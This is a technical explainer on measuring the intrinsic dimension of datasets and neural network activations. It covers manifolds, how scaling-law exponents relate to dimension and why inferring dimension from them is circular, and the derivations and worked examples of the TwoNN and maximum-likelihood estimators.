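# Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets and of neural activations

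## What intrinsic dimension means and why it is measured

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. It can be far smaller than the number of values used to record each point. Researchers estimate it for datasets, such as collections of images or texts, and for a neural network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and output.

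Photographs of a rotating object are a simple example of data with low intrinsic dimension. The Columbia University Image Library, COIL-20, holds greyscale photographs of 20 objects, with 72 views of each as it rotates on a turntable. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal ℤ-Bundles* (2018) treats each photograph as a vector of 448 × 416 pixel values, or a point in a space with an ambient dimension of 186,368. But the photographs of one object differ only in angle, so a single number identifies each one. Since a full turn brings back the first view, the photographs lie along a closed loop, which has intrinsic dimension 1. Carlsson and Carlsson (2026), in *Transport based embeddings with topological guarantees*, recovered this circle of camera angles from the images.

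Intrinsic dimension depends on how the pictures vary, not on how the apparatus moves. A plain round jar looks the same from every side, so its 72 views would collapse to one point, with dimension 0. An object that can rotate freely needs three numbers to specify its orientation. Carlsson and Carlsson also worked with 45,000 views of a tetrahedron, which looks the same after any of twelve rotations. Its images still form a three-dimensional set, but twelve orientations share each image, and the set closes up on itself in a more complicated way than the space of orientations does.

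### Manifolds and pointwise dimension

A manifold is a set that looks, up close, like flat space of some fixed dimension. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold. The surface of the Earth is two-dimensional because latitude and longitude locate any place on it, although a position in space takes three numbers. The intrinsic dimension of data, written d, is the dimension of the manifold on or near which the points lie.

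Mathematicians have several definitions of dimension. Box-counting dimension, for instance, tracks how fast the number of small boxes that cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, go through the main ones and show that they all agree on smooth manifolds. The version that matters most here is the pointwise dimension. Suppose that a probability distribution generates the points, and let P(r) be the chance that a newly drawn point lands within distance r of a given point x. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write the pointwise dimension at x as

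$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(r)}{\log r}.$$

On a manifold with a smooth spread of points, the probability P(r) that a point falls in a ball of radius r is roughly a constant times r^d when r is small, so log P(r)/log r approaches d as r shrinks to 0. If points are spread evenly along a circle of circumference 1, a small ball centered on the circle contains an arc of length about 2r. The ratio is then about log(2r)/log r, which is 0.85 at r = 0.01, 0.95 at r = 0.000001, and 1 in the limit. On a flat sheet, the ball contains a patch of area πr², and the limit is 2. Doubling a small radius doubles the probability on a curve, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in general.

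Real measurements never reach the limit, and noise would make the answer wrong if they did. Camera noise shifts every pixel value a little, so the photographs scatter around their loop in all 186,368 directions. In a ball smaller than the noise, this scatter extends in every direction, so the limit is the ambient dimension. At radii well above the noise and well below the size of the loop, the probability grows as it would on a curve. An estimate of d therefore depends on the scale of measurement, meaning the typical distance between the neighbours that an estimator compares, and this scale shrinks as the sample grows. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, compare each text with its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference texts. They chose so many because small neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates, and they caution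 that a stable estimate is not necessarily a local one.

A finite sample is also, in principle, compatible with more than one dimension. If ten thousand points are scattered over a square, a long enough curve can pass through all of them, so a one-dimensional manifold fits the data perfectly. Binnie and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is a property of the support of the distribution, roughly the region from which points can come, and not of the dataset. Excluding such a curve requires a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend and how closely it may double back on itself. Geometers measure both with the reach, which Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, describe as the largest radius within which every point around the manifold still has a unique nearest point on it. For a circle the reach is the radius, and for the curve through the ten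 thousand points it is tiny. Any estimate of d from data therefore depends on an assumption about how crumpled the manifold may be.

### Intrinsic dimension and linear dimension

Linear dimension is the number of straight directions needed to contain the points, or most of their variance. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because one angle locates any point on it, and linear dimension 2, because no straight line contains it. Linear dimension is usually estimated with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. The estimate is the number of these directions needed to account for a set share of the variance. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) uses a cut-off of 99 per cent and also the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the separate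 directions. A circle has two equal variances, so its participation ratio is exactly 2.

A dataset's intrinsic dimension can be very different from the number of directions that hold most of its variance. As t runs from 0 to 2π, the curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt) has intrinsic dimension 1 but spreads its variance equally over 2k directions. Images easily produce similar curves. When a white dot moves along a row of 100 black pixels, one number gives its position, but each of the 100 pictures lights a different pixel, so the pictures point in 100 mutually perpendicular directions. The number of directions can also be smaller than the intrinsic dimension. A flat strip 100 times as long as it is wide has two dimensions, but more than 99.9 per cent of its variance lies along its length, so a 99 per cent cut-off counts only one direction.

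*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) describes intrinsic dimension as a nonlinear analogue of PCA that counts degrees of freedom locally instead of finding a single rank for the whole dataset. The comparison is useful, but neither number can replace the other.

### The manifold hypothesis

The turntable photographs lie on a manifold because of how they were taken. Nobody designed pictures from the web or sentences to have this structure. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that such data nonetheless lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension than the space around it. Schulte and Rügamer note that its validity remains in dispute.

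The main argument that high-dimensional data have a low intrinsic dimension d is based on the success of deep learning. The number of points needed to fill a region evenly grows exponentially with the region's dimension, so no training set comes close to filling a space with thousands of axes. Networks learn from such data anyway, which is less of a puzzle if the data occupy only a few dimensions and networks can adapt to them. But a learning problem can also be easy because the function to learn is simple. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives the example of a loss (the error that training reduces) that splits into separate terms, each depending on a different group of variables. A network can learn each term on its own, so the difficulty depends on the size of the largest group rather than on the total number of dimensions. Good performance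 on high-dimensional data is therefore only weak evidence that d is low, and one has to measure d itself.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a basic layer, which multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds a second vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. A layer's activation for a given input is the vector it outputs. Ten thousand images therefore yield ten thousand activation vectors at each layer, and the intrinsic dimension of these vectors can be estimated in the same way as that of the images. The ambient dimension is the layer's width, which is the number of coordinates in each activation vector and is often in the hundreds or thousands.

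Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute an activation vector for each token at each layer. Researchers who want one point per text usually take the last token's vector, because in a model that predicts text from left to right, it can carry information about everything before it.

Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input x to its output f(x), so that the next layer receives x + f(x). Residual networks (ResNets), a common design for images, and transformers, the dominant design for language, both rely on them. The running sum is called the residual stream. A late activation in a transformer's residual stream is therefore the token's initial vector plus the vectors that all the earlier layers have added.

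### Unions, products and sums

A dataset or a set of activations may involve several manifolds at once, and the way they combine affects what its dimension is.

In a union of manifolds, each point lies on one of the manifolds. Two separate loops drawn on a page form a union whose dimension is still 1, since a point on either loop can only move along that loop. The photographs of all 20 turntable objects form a union of 20 loops. The manifolds in a union can also have different dimensions. According to Schulte and Rügamer, Brown and colleagues found in 2023 that the classes in several standard image datasets seem to occupy disconnected regions with different estimated dimensions. The pointwise dimension then depends on the point's class, and a single figure for the whole dataset doesn't show how the classes differ.

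In a product of manifolds, each point combines one position on every manifold, in separate coordinates. For example, an angle a on one loop and an angle b on another give the point (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b). These points have four coordinates but two degrees of freedom, and they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The dimension of a product is the sum of the dimensions of its manifolds. Koulakis and Seibold use products to describe dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 pixel images of a square, an ellipse and a heart. The images of each shape vary in size, horizontal position, vertical position and rotation, so they model each shape as a product of three intervals and a circle, with d = 4 inside an ambient dimension of 4,096. They model the whole dataset as a union of three such manifolds. The product here describes the four properties that vary, rather than separate groups of pixels, because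 all four affect the same pixels.

In a sum, each point is the vector sum of one point from each manifold, all in the same space. Adding the two loops instead of writing their coordinates side by side gives (cos a + cos b, sin a + sin b), where both loops contribute to each of the two coordinates. The sums fill a disc of radius 2, in which neither loop is visible. Exchanging a and b gives the same point, so the vector no longer determines which loop contributed what. If the loops lay in perpendicular planes of a four-dimensional space, their sum would be the torus again. The dimensions of the summands generally add, as they do in a product, when the space has enough dimensions. A third loop in the same plane adds another angle, but the set still has dimension 2 because it cannot exceed the dimension of the plane.

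Sums matter because researchers suspect that networks compute them. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, often with more concept directions than the space has dimensions. Levine notes that the overlap is tolerable when few of the concepts are active together. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, extends the idea from single directions to manifolds. A date, for example, varies along a line, and a network may represent it by a curve that bends through several dimensions of the activation space. Modell writes the activation as

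$$x=\phi_1(z_1)+\cdots+\phi_m(z_m)+\eta(\xi),$$

where each z is the value of one concept, φ maps it to a point on that concept's manifold, and η(ξ) stands for the rest of the input's meaning. The possible combinations of concept values form a product, whereas the activations that represent them form a sum.

### Why researchers measure d

Learning from data takes fewer samples when d is low. Koulakis and Seibold set out a theorem by Genovese and colleagues (2012) on how precisely one can locate an unknown smooth manifold from n samples with a little noise. The worst-case error of the best possible method shrinks as n to the power −2/(2 + d), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the exponent does not depend on the ambient dimension. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many samples when d is 1, eight times as many when d is 4, and about 2,000 times as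 many when d is 20. Finding a manifold is a different task from classifying images or predicting text, but the theorem shows how quickly the number of samples needed can grow with each further dimension.

Sharma and Kaplan also expect the loss to fall faster as a network gains parameters when d is smaller. Other researchers use d to study how layers transform their inputs. Domenichelli and colleagues found that the average pointwise estimate in three language models rises from the early to the middle layers and then falls or levels off. Studies of image networks report a similar rise and fall, which some researchers interpret as the emergence of abstract representations. Schulte and Rügamer doubt that the estimates follow the true dimension at all.

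If d determines how fast the loss falls, one can infer d from the observed fall, but that value cannot then explain the fall. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that for real data their theory would be "tautological" without an independent measurement of d, and they take that measurement from distances between activations. They also warn that Transformers and ResNets may superimpose several manifolds in their activations, in which case the measured dimension may exceed the true one.

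## Why the dimension cannot be read off the scaling exponent

Researchers find a scaling exponent by training networks of several sizes on one task and plotting the loss against the number of parameters N, with both axes logarithmic. The points often fall near a straight line, so the loss is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where the exponent α is the steepness of the line. Sharma and Kaplan quote values of about 0.076 for language models and about 0.5 for image classification. Halving the loss takes four times as many parameters at α = 0.5 and about 9,000 times as many at α = 0.076. Sharma and Kaplan attribute the difference to the intrinsic dimension d. Several later papers use their theory to infer d from α, but the theory does not allow that inference.

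### From cells in a cube to 4/d

The derivation begins with a function f on the d-dimensional unit cube. A simple model of f cuts the cube into N equal cells of side s and stores one value for each. Then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). With 100 cells, s is 0.1 in two dimensions and about 0.63 in ten.

Suppose f changes by at most λ per unit of distance. Two points in the same cell are at most s√d apart, so approximating f throughout the cell by its value at one point gives an error of at most λs√d and a squared error of at most λ²s²d. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as s², which is N^(−2/d).

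A model that fits a tilted plane in each cell does better. If f is smooth, the plane matches both the value and the slope of f, so the error grows with the square of the distance and is of order s². The squared error is then of order s⁴, and the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, compute functions made of such flat pieces. They can have far more pieces than parameters, but N parameters cannot set all the pieces independently, so Sharma and Kaplan take N as the effective number of cells. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, gives the same exponent, because its excess over the lowest possible value is also quadratic in small errors. The last step is a conjecture: a trained network works on the data manifold as the simple model works on the cube. The d in the formula then becomes the intrinsic dimension, and

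$$L(N)\propto N^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx\frac{4}{d}.$$

Halving the cell width s multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, which means 16 times the parameters at d = 4 and about 10^15 times at d = 50. The loss falls by a factor of 16 in both cases, so α is 1 at d = 4 and 0.08 at d = 50.

The 4 comes from assuming that the pieces are linear and the loss is quadratic. With polynomial pieces of degree k and a loss that grows as the p-th power of the error, the same argument gives α = (k + 1)p/d. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extend the reasoning to dataset size in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. The distance from a test point to the nearest of D training points shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the loss falls as some power of that distance. The power is at least 2, and typically at least 4 if the network fits well with linear pieces.

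### Why the result is an inequality

The argument about cells gives a loss that N parameters can reach on any smooth function. The loss is no lower for a generic function, but it may be lower for a simple one. For example, a single plane fits a linear function over the whole cube, however many dimensions the cube has. A loss that splits into separate terms is also easier to reduce than its total dimension suggests. With three terms of three variables each, Sharma and Kaplan's theory gives α = 4/3, so 4/α is 3 although the data have nine dimensions. The theory therefore predicts α ≥ 4/d, which makes 4/α a lower bound on d.

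This lower limit on d holds only if the function is smooth. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, point to turbulent fluids, where the velocity difference between nearby points grows as the distance to the power h = 1/3, not in proportion to it. For such rough targets, they give an exponent of 4h/d, which would make 4/α three times the true dimension. The cell argument gives an even smaller exponent, 2h/d, because tilting the pieces does not help when the function has no slope.

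In some regimes α does not depend on d. Bahri and colleagues show that when a network of fixed size trains on a very large dataset, the excess loss falls as 1/D for any data and architecture. Since α is 1 in this regime, estimating d as 4/α would give four for every dataset.

### The circular step

Suppose a researcher fits α = 0.25 and, assuming α = 4/d, reports an intrinsic dimension of 4/0.25 = 16. Putting 16 back into the formula returns 0.25, but the same calculation would recover any exponent, whatever its cause, so it doesn't test the formula. A test requires measuring d independently of α. Sharma and Kaplan, who saw this problem, measured d above 90 in the activations of a GPT-2 language model, where 4/α gives 53.

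Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, start from two power laws in the size T of the training set. The average distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as T^(−1/d), and the loss shrinks as T^(−α). Following Sharma and Kaplan, they assume that the loss depends on the distance and combine the two laws to get d = c/α, where c is an unspecified constant. They checked this relation on their own synthetic data, where distances shrank as T^(−α/12), so c = 12. But in a footnote they conclude from published exponents that language and image data have fewer intrinsic dimensions than input dimensions, without measuring neighbour distances for either.

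Researchers have also begun to read dimension off the scaling exponent for other kinds of data. The paper on *DIVER-1* (2025), a model trained on electrical recordings from inside the skull, presents the dataset-size exponent as informative about the dimension of brain signals.

Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, derive only the inequality d ≥ 2/α. Their constant is 2 because they assume a less smooth target, as in the piecewise constant fit. In an appendix they nevertheless set d equal to 2/α for four exponents that other groups published between 2020 and 2022. The table also lists the values a constant of 4 would give.

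| Published exponent | α | 2/α | 4/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 2020 fit | 0.076 | 26.3 | 52.6 |
| Language, 2022 fit | 0.35 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Video | 0.24 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

Changing only the constant moves the first value from 26 to 53, and Maloney and colleagues' constant of 12 would make it 158. The two language rows differ by more than a factor of four. Miñoza and colleagues attribute this to the 2020 models having trained on too little data, which means that the supposed dimension of language changed with the training recipe. They describe the values as order-of-magnitude estimates, but also call their spread "consistent with the manifold hypothesis", arguing that mathematics has fewer degrees of freedom than language. But their preferred value for language, 5.7, is barely higher than the 5.3 for mathematics, and any exponents of roughly this size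 would have been equally consistent with the hypothesis.

The estimate of α also depends on the fitting method. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss levels off above zero, and a fit that leaves out this floor gives too small an α. Succi and colleagues write the loss, relative to its starting value, as p + (1 − p)N^(−1/3), where p is the floor. If p is 1 per cent, the two terms are equal when N is about 970,000. The local slope there is 1/6 instead of 1/3, so the converted dimension 4/α is 24 instead of 12. At N = 10^9 it is about 133, though neither the data nor the true exponent has changed.

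Succi and colleagues go in the other direction, from d to α. They take α ~ 4/d from Sharma and Kaplan and put the intrinsic dimension for language models at about 100. They conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have α below 0.1, which they consider too small for continued scaling to be sustainable. The argument isn't circular, since they don't derive d from α, but they give no measurement or source for their value of d. Their conclusion also reverses the inequality in the theory, which gives α of at least 0.1 at d = 40. A larger d lowers that minimum, but α can still be well above it.

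### 4/α as an effective dimension

It is legitimate to call 4/α a dimension if this is only a name. Sharma and Kaplan relate it to box counting, but they count the components needed to approximate a set to a given quality, measured by the loss, instead of the boxes needed to cover it. This gives a fractal-like dimension that is proportional to 4/α and need not be a whole number. Researchers can use it to estimate how many more components they will need to reduce the loss further.

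A dimension computed from the scaling exponent α depends on the data, the task, the network and the training together, and it adds no information beyond α. It cannot show that the data lie near a manifold of that dimension. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) studies how the results of k-means, a method that groups points around k centres, scale with k. For each dataset, it lists the dimension 2/ε, computed from a scaling exponent ε, next to a separate estimate from the distances between neighbouring points.

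### Exponents that need no manifold

Inferring d from α would be safer if nothing except a manifold could produce a power law. Several other theories do so.

One group of theories starts from the spectrum of the data, the list of variances along perpendicular directions in decreasing order. If the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−(1+α)) and a model captures the N largest, the loss is the sum of the rest, which is proportional to N^(−α). Bahri and colleagues connect this account to the manifold account through kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are. On a d-dimensional manifold, the spectrum of a kernel with t continuous derivatives falls at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). When it falls exactly that fast, α = t/d. Even then, the loss curve gives only the ratio t/d, which is 0.1 both for four derivatives on 40 dimensions and for one derivative on 10.

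Data can have a power-law spectrum without lying on a low-dimensional manifold, however. The synthetic points of Maloney and colleagues have M independent components (M = 3,000 in one set of simulations), so their pointwise dimension is M. The distances between neighbours still depended on α and not on M. At the scale of those samples, the distances reflected how quickly the variance fell from one component to the next.

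Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, derive a scaling law without geometry. They criticise manifold theories for overlooking the discrete, heavy-tailed character of natural data. In their model, the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1, and a learner acquires the most common patterns first. A pattern is likely to appear in D samples if its frequency is above roughly 1/D, so the learner reaches a rank of about D^(1/a). The loss is the total frequency of the patterns it has not learned, which is proportional to D^(−(a−1)/a). For a = 1.5, the dataset-size exponent is 1/3. Converting it with 4/α would give 12 dimensions, although the data in this model are a list of separate patterns with no geometry.

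Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the dataset-size exponent from two properties of a text collection. The uncertainty about the next token that remains after n tokens of context falls as n^(−γ), and the correlation between two tokens a distance n apart falls as n^(−β). With P training tokens, sampling noise of order P^(−1/2) hides any weaker correlation, so a model can use context only up to a length of P^(1/(2β)). Its loss is limited by the uncertainty at that length, which falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), so the exponent is γ/(2β).

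They measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, from which they predicted an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, they predicted 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the loss curves of small transformers that they trained from scratch. The test depends partly on trained networks, since they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, but several architectures gave similar values. It also covers only contexts of a few tens of tokens. Still, the test isn't circular, because they fixed the inputs before comparing the prediction with the loss curve, and the two could have disagreed.

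In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derive a scaling exponent from superposition. Their small model compresses many features into vectors of width m and then reconstructs them. When it represents only the most common features, the exponent depends on how fast feature frequencies fall. When it represents all of them, their directions must overlap, and the squared overlap between directions packed into m dimensions is about 1/m. The loss then falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. They found the same dependence on width in four families of open language models.

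Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, build on this result and argue that the exponents of current language models are fixed. They add an error that falls as one over the number of layers. The number of parameters N grows as the width squared times the depth, so if a model keeps its best proportions as it grows, its width grows as N^(1/3) and its loss falls as N^(−1/3). They also derive an exponent of 1/3 for dataset size, from the way training sharpens a model's predictions. Changing the data would mostly change the constant in front of the power law. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and it seems hard to reconcile with the different exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues found for two collections of text. If it is right, 4/α is about 12 for any text and gives almost no information about the data.

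### How independent a value of d can be

The loss curve has several possible explanations, so d has to be estimated from something else. The available sources vary in how independent they are of the curve. A value computed from the exponent depends on the curve entirely, so it cannot test whether dimension explains the curve.

Estimating d from a trained network's activations does not require a loss curve. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a study of networks that send each input to a few of many sub-networks, estimates d this way for each layer and fits the exponents separately. But training and the task shape the activations. Maloney and colleagues give the example of black and white images with a label that depends only on whether the first pixel is on. A network trained on them can ignore every other pixel, so its activations might have a dimension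 close to 1. Sharma and Kaplan see this dependence on the task as an advantage, because they define the data manifold by the features that the task needs. However, a change in training could then alter d and α together. The estimate also stops being independent of the exponent if a layer is chosen because its d matches α. Sharma and Kaplan noticed that the first attention layer of GPT-2 gave values close to 4/α, but did not count this as confirmation because that layer's activations need not capture what the model uses for its final predictions.

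Measuring d on the raw images or texts gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the network, but it includes every variation in the data, whether or not that variation helps with the task. In the single-pixel example, the estimate would count all the ways in which the images differ.

The most independent value of d is one that researchers know by construction. They can generate inputs with a chosen number of free variables, or take a problem where theory supplies the number. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) studies networks that approximate the scattering amplitudes of particle physics, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is. In this problem, d equals the number of degrees of freedom of the collision.

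An independent measurement of the dimension can still be wrong. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The exact solution is a set of points that a symmetry maps onto one another, not samples from a manifold, and the paper treats intrinsic dimension as undefined there. After a perturbation, the estimator still returned a plausible number. The fitted scaling exponent was stable at each clock size but changed by about half between sizes.

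## How the estimators work

On a d-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows as r^d. A single count doesn't reveal d, because it also depends on how densely the points lie. Thirty points within a given radius could come from a densely sampled curve or a sparsely sampled surface. The most widely used estimators cancel out the effect of density by comparing the distances from one point to several of its neighbours.

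### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only two distances per point, r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. The estimator is based on the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is always at least 1.

The derivation assumes that the density ρ, the number of points per unit of d-dimensional volume, is constant around each point out to its second neighbour. Independent points at constant density follow a Poisson law, so a region of volume V is empty with probability e^(−ρV). If we cut the region into tiny cells of volume δ, each cell is empty with probability 1 − ρδ. All V/δ cells are then empty with probability (1 − ρδ)^(V/δ), which approaches e^(−ρV) as the cells shrink.

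Let v be the volume of the ball that just reaches the nearest neighbour. This volume exceeds any given value only if a ball of that size is empty, so its probability density is ρe^(−ρv). The ratio μ exceeds some number t if the shell between the radii r₁ and tr₁ is empty too. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the shell has volume (t^d − 1)v. Its contents don't depend on what lies inside r₁, so the two probabilities multiply, and adding up over all values of v gives

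$$P(\mu>t)=\int_0^\infty \rho e^{-\rho v}\,e^{-\rho(t^d-1)v}\,dv=\int_0^\infty \rho e^{-\rho t^d v}\,dv=t^{-d}.$$

The density has cancelled. Packing the points more tightly shrinks r₁ and r₂ by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

There is a shorter way to derive the same formula. For a fixed r₂, the one closer point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The probability that it lies within r₂/t of the centre is therefore t^(−d), the fraction of the ball's volume that this region occupies. The same reasoning gives the formulas for larger numbers of neighbours.

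To get d from data, let C(μ) be the share of ratios that are no larger than μ. The formula says that C(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log\bigl(1-C(\mu)\bigr)=d\,\log\mu .$$

Plotting the left side against log μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues sort the N ratios, set C to i/N for the i-th smallest, and fit the line. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few isolated points with very large ratios can tilt the line. In a heavy-tailed sample of known dimension 20, the fit gave a dimension of about 6 with every ratio included and about 22 without the largest tenth.

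### A worked example

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470, which sum to about 1.097.

Maximum likelihood picks the d under which these ratios are most probable. The probability density of a ratio is dμ^(−d−1), the slope of C, so the logarithm of the likelihood of n ratios is n log d − (d + 1)Σ log μ. It is largest at

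$$\hat d=\frac{n}{\sum_i\log\mu_i},$$

which here is 5/1.097, or about 4.6.

This estimate is too high on average, because a sum that is too small raises the estimate more than a sum that is too large by the same amount lowers it. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) give the unbiased version in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, which replaces n with n − 1. For the five ratios, the unbiased estimate is 4/1.097, or about 3.6. With ten thousand points the correction would be negligible.

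The straight-line fit on the same data gives about 5.3. It leaves out the largest ratio, for which C = 1 and the logarithm is infinite. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) instead estimates the dimension from the median ratio. Half the ratios exceed the median t, so t^(−d) = 1/2 and d = log 2 / log t. The median here is 1.20, which gives 3.8.

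These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in five points. The formula of Denti and colleagues gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 9.3. If the ratios are independent, the relative error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, to 1 per cent for 10,000 points. They aren't quite independent, since nearby points share neighbours, but Denti and colleagues cite a study in which thinning out the sample to avoid this hardly changed the estimates.

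### Why a large d is hard to read

The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which quickly approaches 1 as d grows. The table shows how this affects an estimate based on the median. Its last column gives the factor by which the number of points must increase to halve the distances between neighbours.

| True d | Median ratio | Estimate if the median is 0.001 too large | Factor in points to halve distances |
|---|---|---|---|
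| 2 | 1.414 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 20 | 1.035 | 19.5 | about a million |
| 100 | 1.007 | 87 | about 10^30 |

In high dimensions, a small departure from constant density that would be harmless in two dimensions shifts the estimate by many dimensions. Numerical precision is not the problem, since a computer can easily distinguish 1.007 from 1.008. The usual remedy is to collect more data, which brings neighbours closer together and makes the assumption of constant density more accurate, but this hardly helps at d = 100. In practice, most estimates of high dimensions are too low.

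### What locally constant density requires

The density can vary across the dataset, as long as it is nearly constant within each neighbourhood. Even a steady increase in density from one side of a neighbourhood to the other does not affect the distances, because they depend only on how many points lie within each radius, and the extra points on the denser side make up for the missing ones on the other. Errors come from density that peaks or dips within the neighbourhood, from edges and from curvature.

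When the ball around a point extends past an edge of the manifold, the part outside is empty, so the count rises more slowly than r^d and the estimate falls. Curvature usually raises the estimate. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two points is shorter than the arc between them, so a ball contains more of the circle than it would of a straight line. When the ball's radius is √2, it reaches a quarter of the way round the circle in each direction, and the count grows as if the dimension were 1.27.

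Noise inflates the estimate when the distances between neighbours are smaller than the width of the noise. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond the noise* that estimates can be too high both at small scales, because of noise, and at large scales, because of curvature and the manifold's overall shape. The useful scales, if there are any, lie in between.

TwoNN uses the smallest scale that a sample offers, so noise affects it strongly. Facco and colleagues increase the scale by dividing the dataset into subsets of N points, estimating d for each, and averaging the results. They repeat this for different N and take the value where the average plateaus as the relevant dimension. With 50,000 points on a plane and slight noise in 20 directions, the average stays at 2 for N around 1,000 and rises for larger N, as the noise begins to affect the estimates. However, each small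 subset gives a much less certain estimate.

### The maximum likelihood estimator

An older method, from Levina and Bickel's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), also starts from the Poisson law but uses more neighbours. It finds the d that makes the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours most likely. Researchers usually call this method the MLE, although TwoNN has a maximum likelihood version too.

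The shortcut from the two-neighbour case gives the formula. Fix the distance r_k to the k-th neighbour. The k − 1 closer ones are then independent and equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, so for each of them r_k/r_j exceeds t with probability t^(−d). The logarithm of such a ratio is 1/d on average. One therefore averages the k − 1 logarithms and inverts the result:

$$\hat d_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

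Inverting an average biases the estimate upwards, as in the worked example. Its expected value is d(k − 1)/(k − 2), which is infinite at k = 2, twice the true dimension at k = 3 and 12.5 per cent too high at k = 10. Levina and Bickel note that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes the bias. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of d/√(k − 3), or about a quarter of d with 20 neighbours, so the estimate at a single point is rough.

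Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points, and then over every k from 10 to 20. In a 2005 comment on their paper, MacKay and Ghahramani proposed averaging the inverses of the estimates and then inverting the average. Maximum likelihood requires this if all the points have the same dimension. Binnie and colleagues report that their method improves the results considerably when k is small.

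The five ratios from before show why. Taken one point at a time, with k = 2, they give estimates of 20.5, 10.5, 5.5, 3.3 and 2.1. The plain average is 8.4, mostly because of the first two points, whose neighbours happen to be at similar distances. Averaging the inverses gives 4.6 again, the maximum likelihood value for the five points together. Denti and colleagues arrive at the same pooled formula by another route, with a small-sample correction:

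$$\hat d=\frac{n(k-1)-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\left(r_{i,k}/r_{i,j}\right)}.$$

For k = 2 this is the corrected TwoNN estimate from the worked example.

Pooling the points is reasonable only if they all have the same dimension. If half the points lie on a manifold of dimension 2 and half on one of dimension 10, the average inverse is 0.3, so the pooled estimate is 3.3. The plain average of the two dimensions is 6, and neither number is the dimension at any of the points. Such a union bends the TwoNN plot, because the largest ratios come mostly from the two-dimensional part. It is therefore worth checking the plot, or the distribution of single-point estimates, before quoting one number.

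The MLE assumes that density is constant out to the k-th neighbour, while TwoNN assumes this only out to the second. A larger k makes the MLE steadier, but it also widens the neighbourhood, so the curvature and edges of the data affect the estimate more.

### Comparing neighbours further out

Sharma and Kaplan keep the TwoNN fit but replace the second neighbour with the k-th, so that μ_k = r_k/r₁. With r_k fixed, the ratio is at most t if all k − 1 closer neighbours lie further out than r_k/t. Each does so with probability 1 − t^(−d), which gives

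$$C(\mu_k)=\left(1-\mu_k^{-d}\right)^{k-1},\qquad d=-\frac{\log\left(1-C(\mu_k)^{1/(k-1)}\right)}{\log\mu_k}.$$

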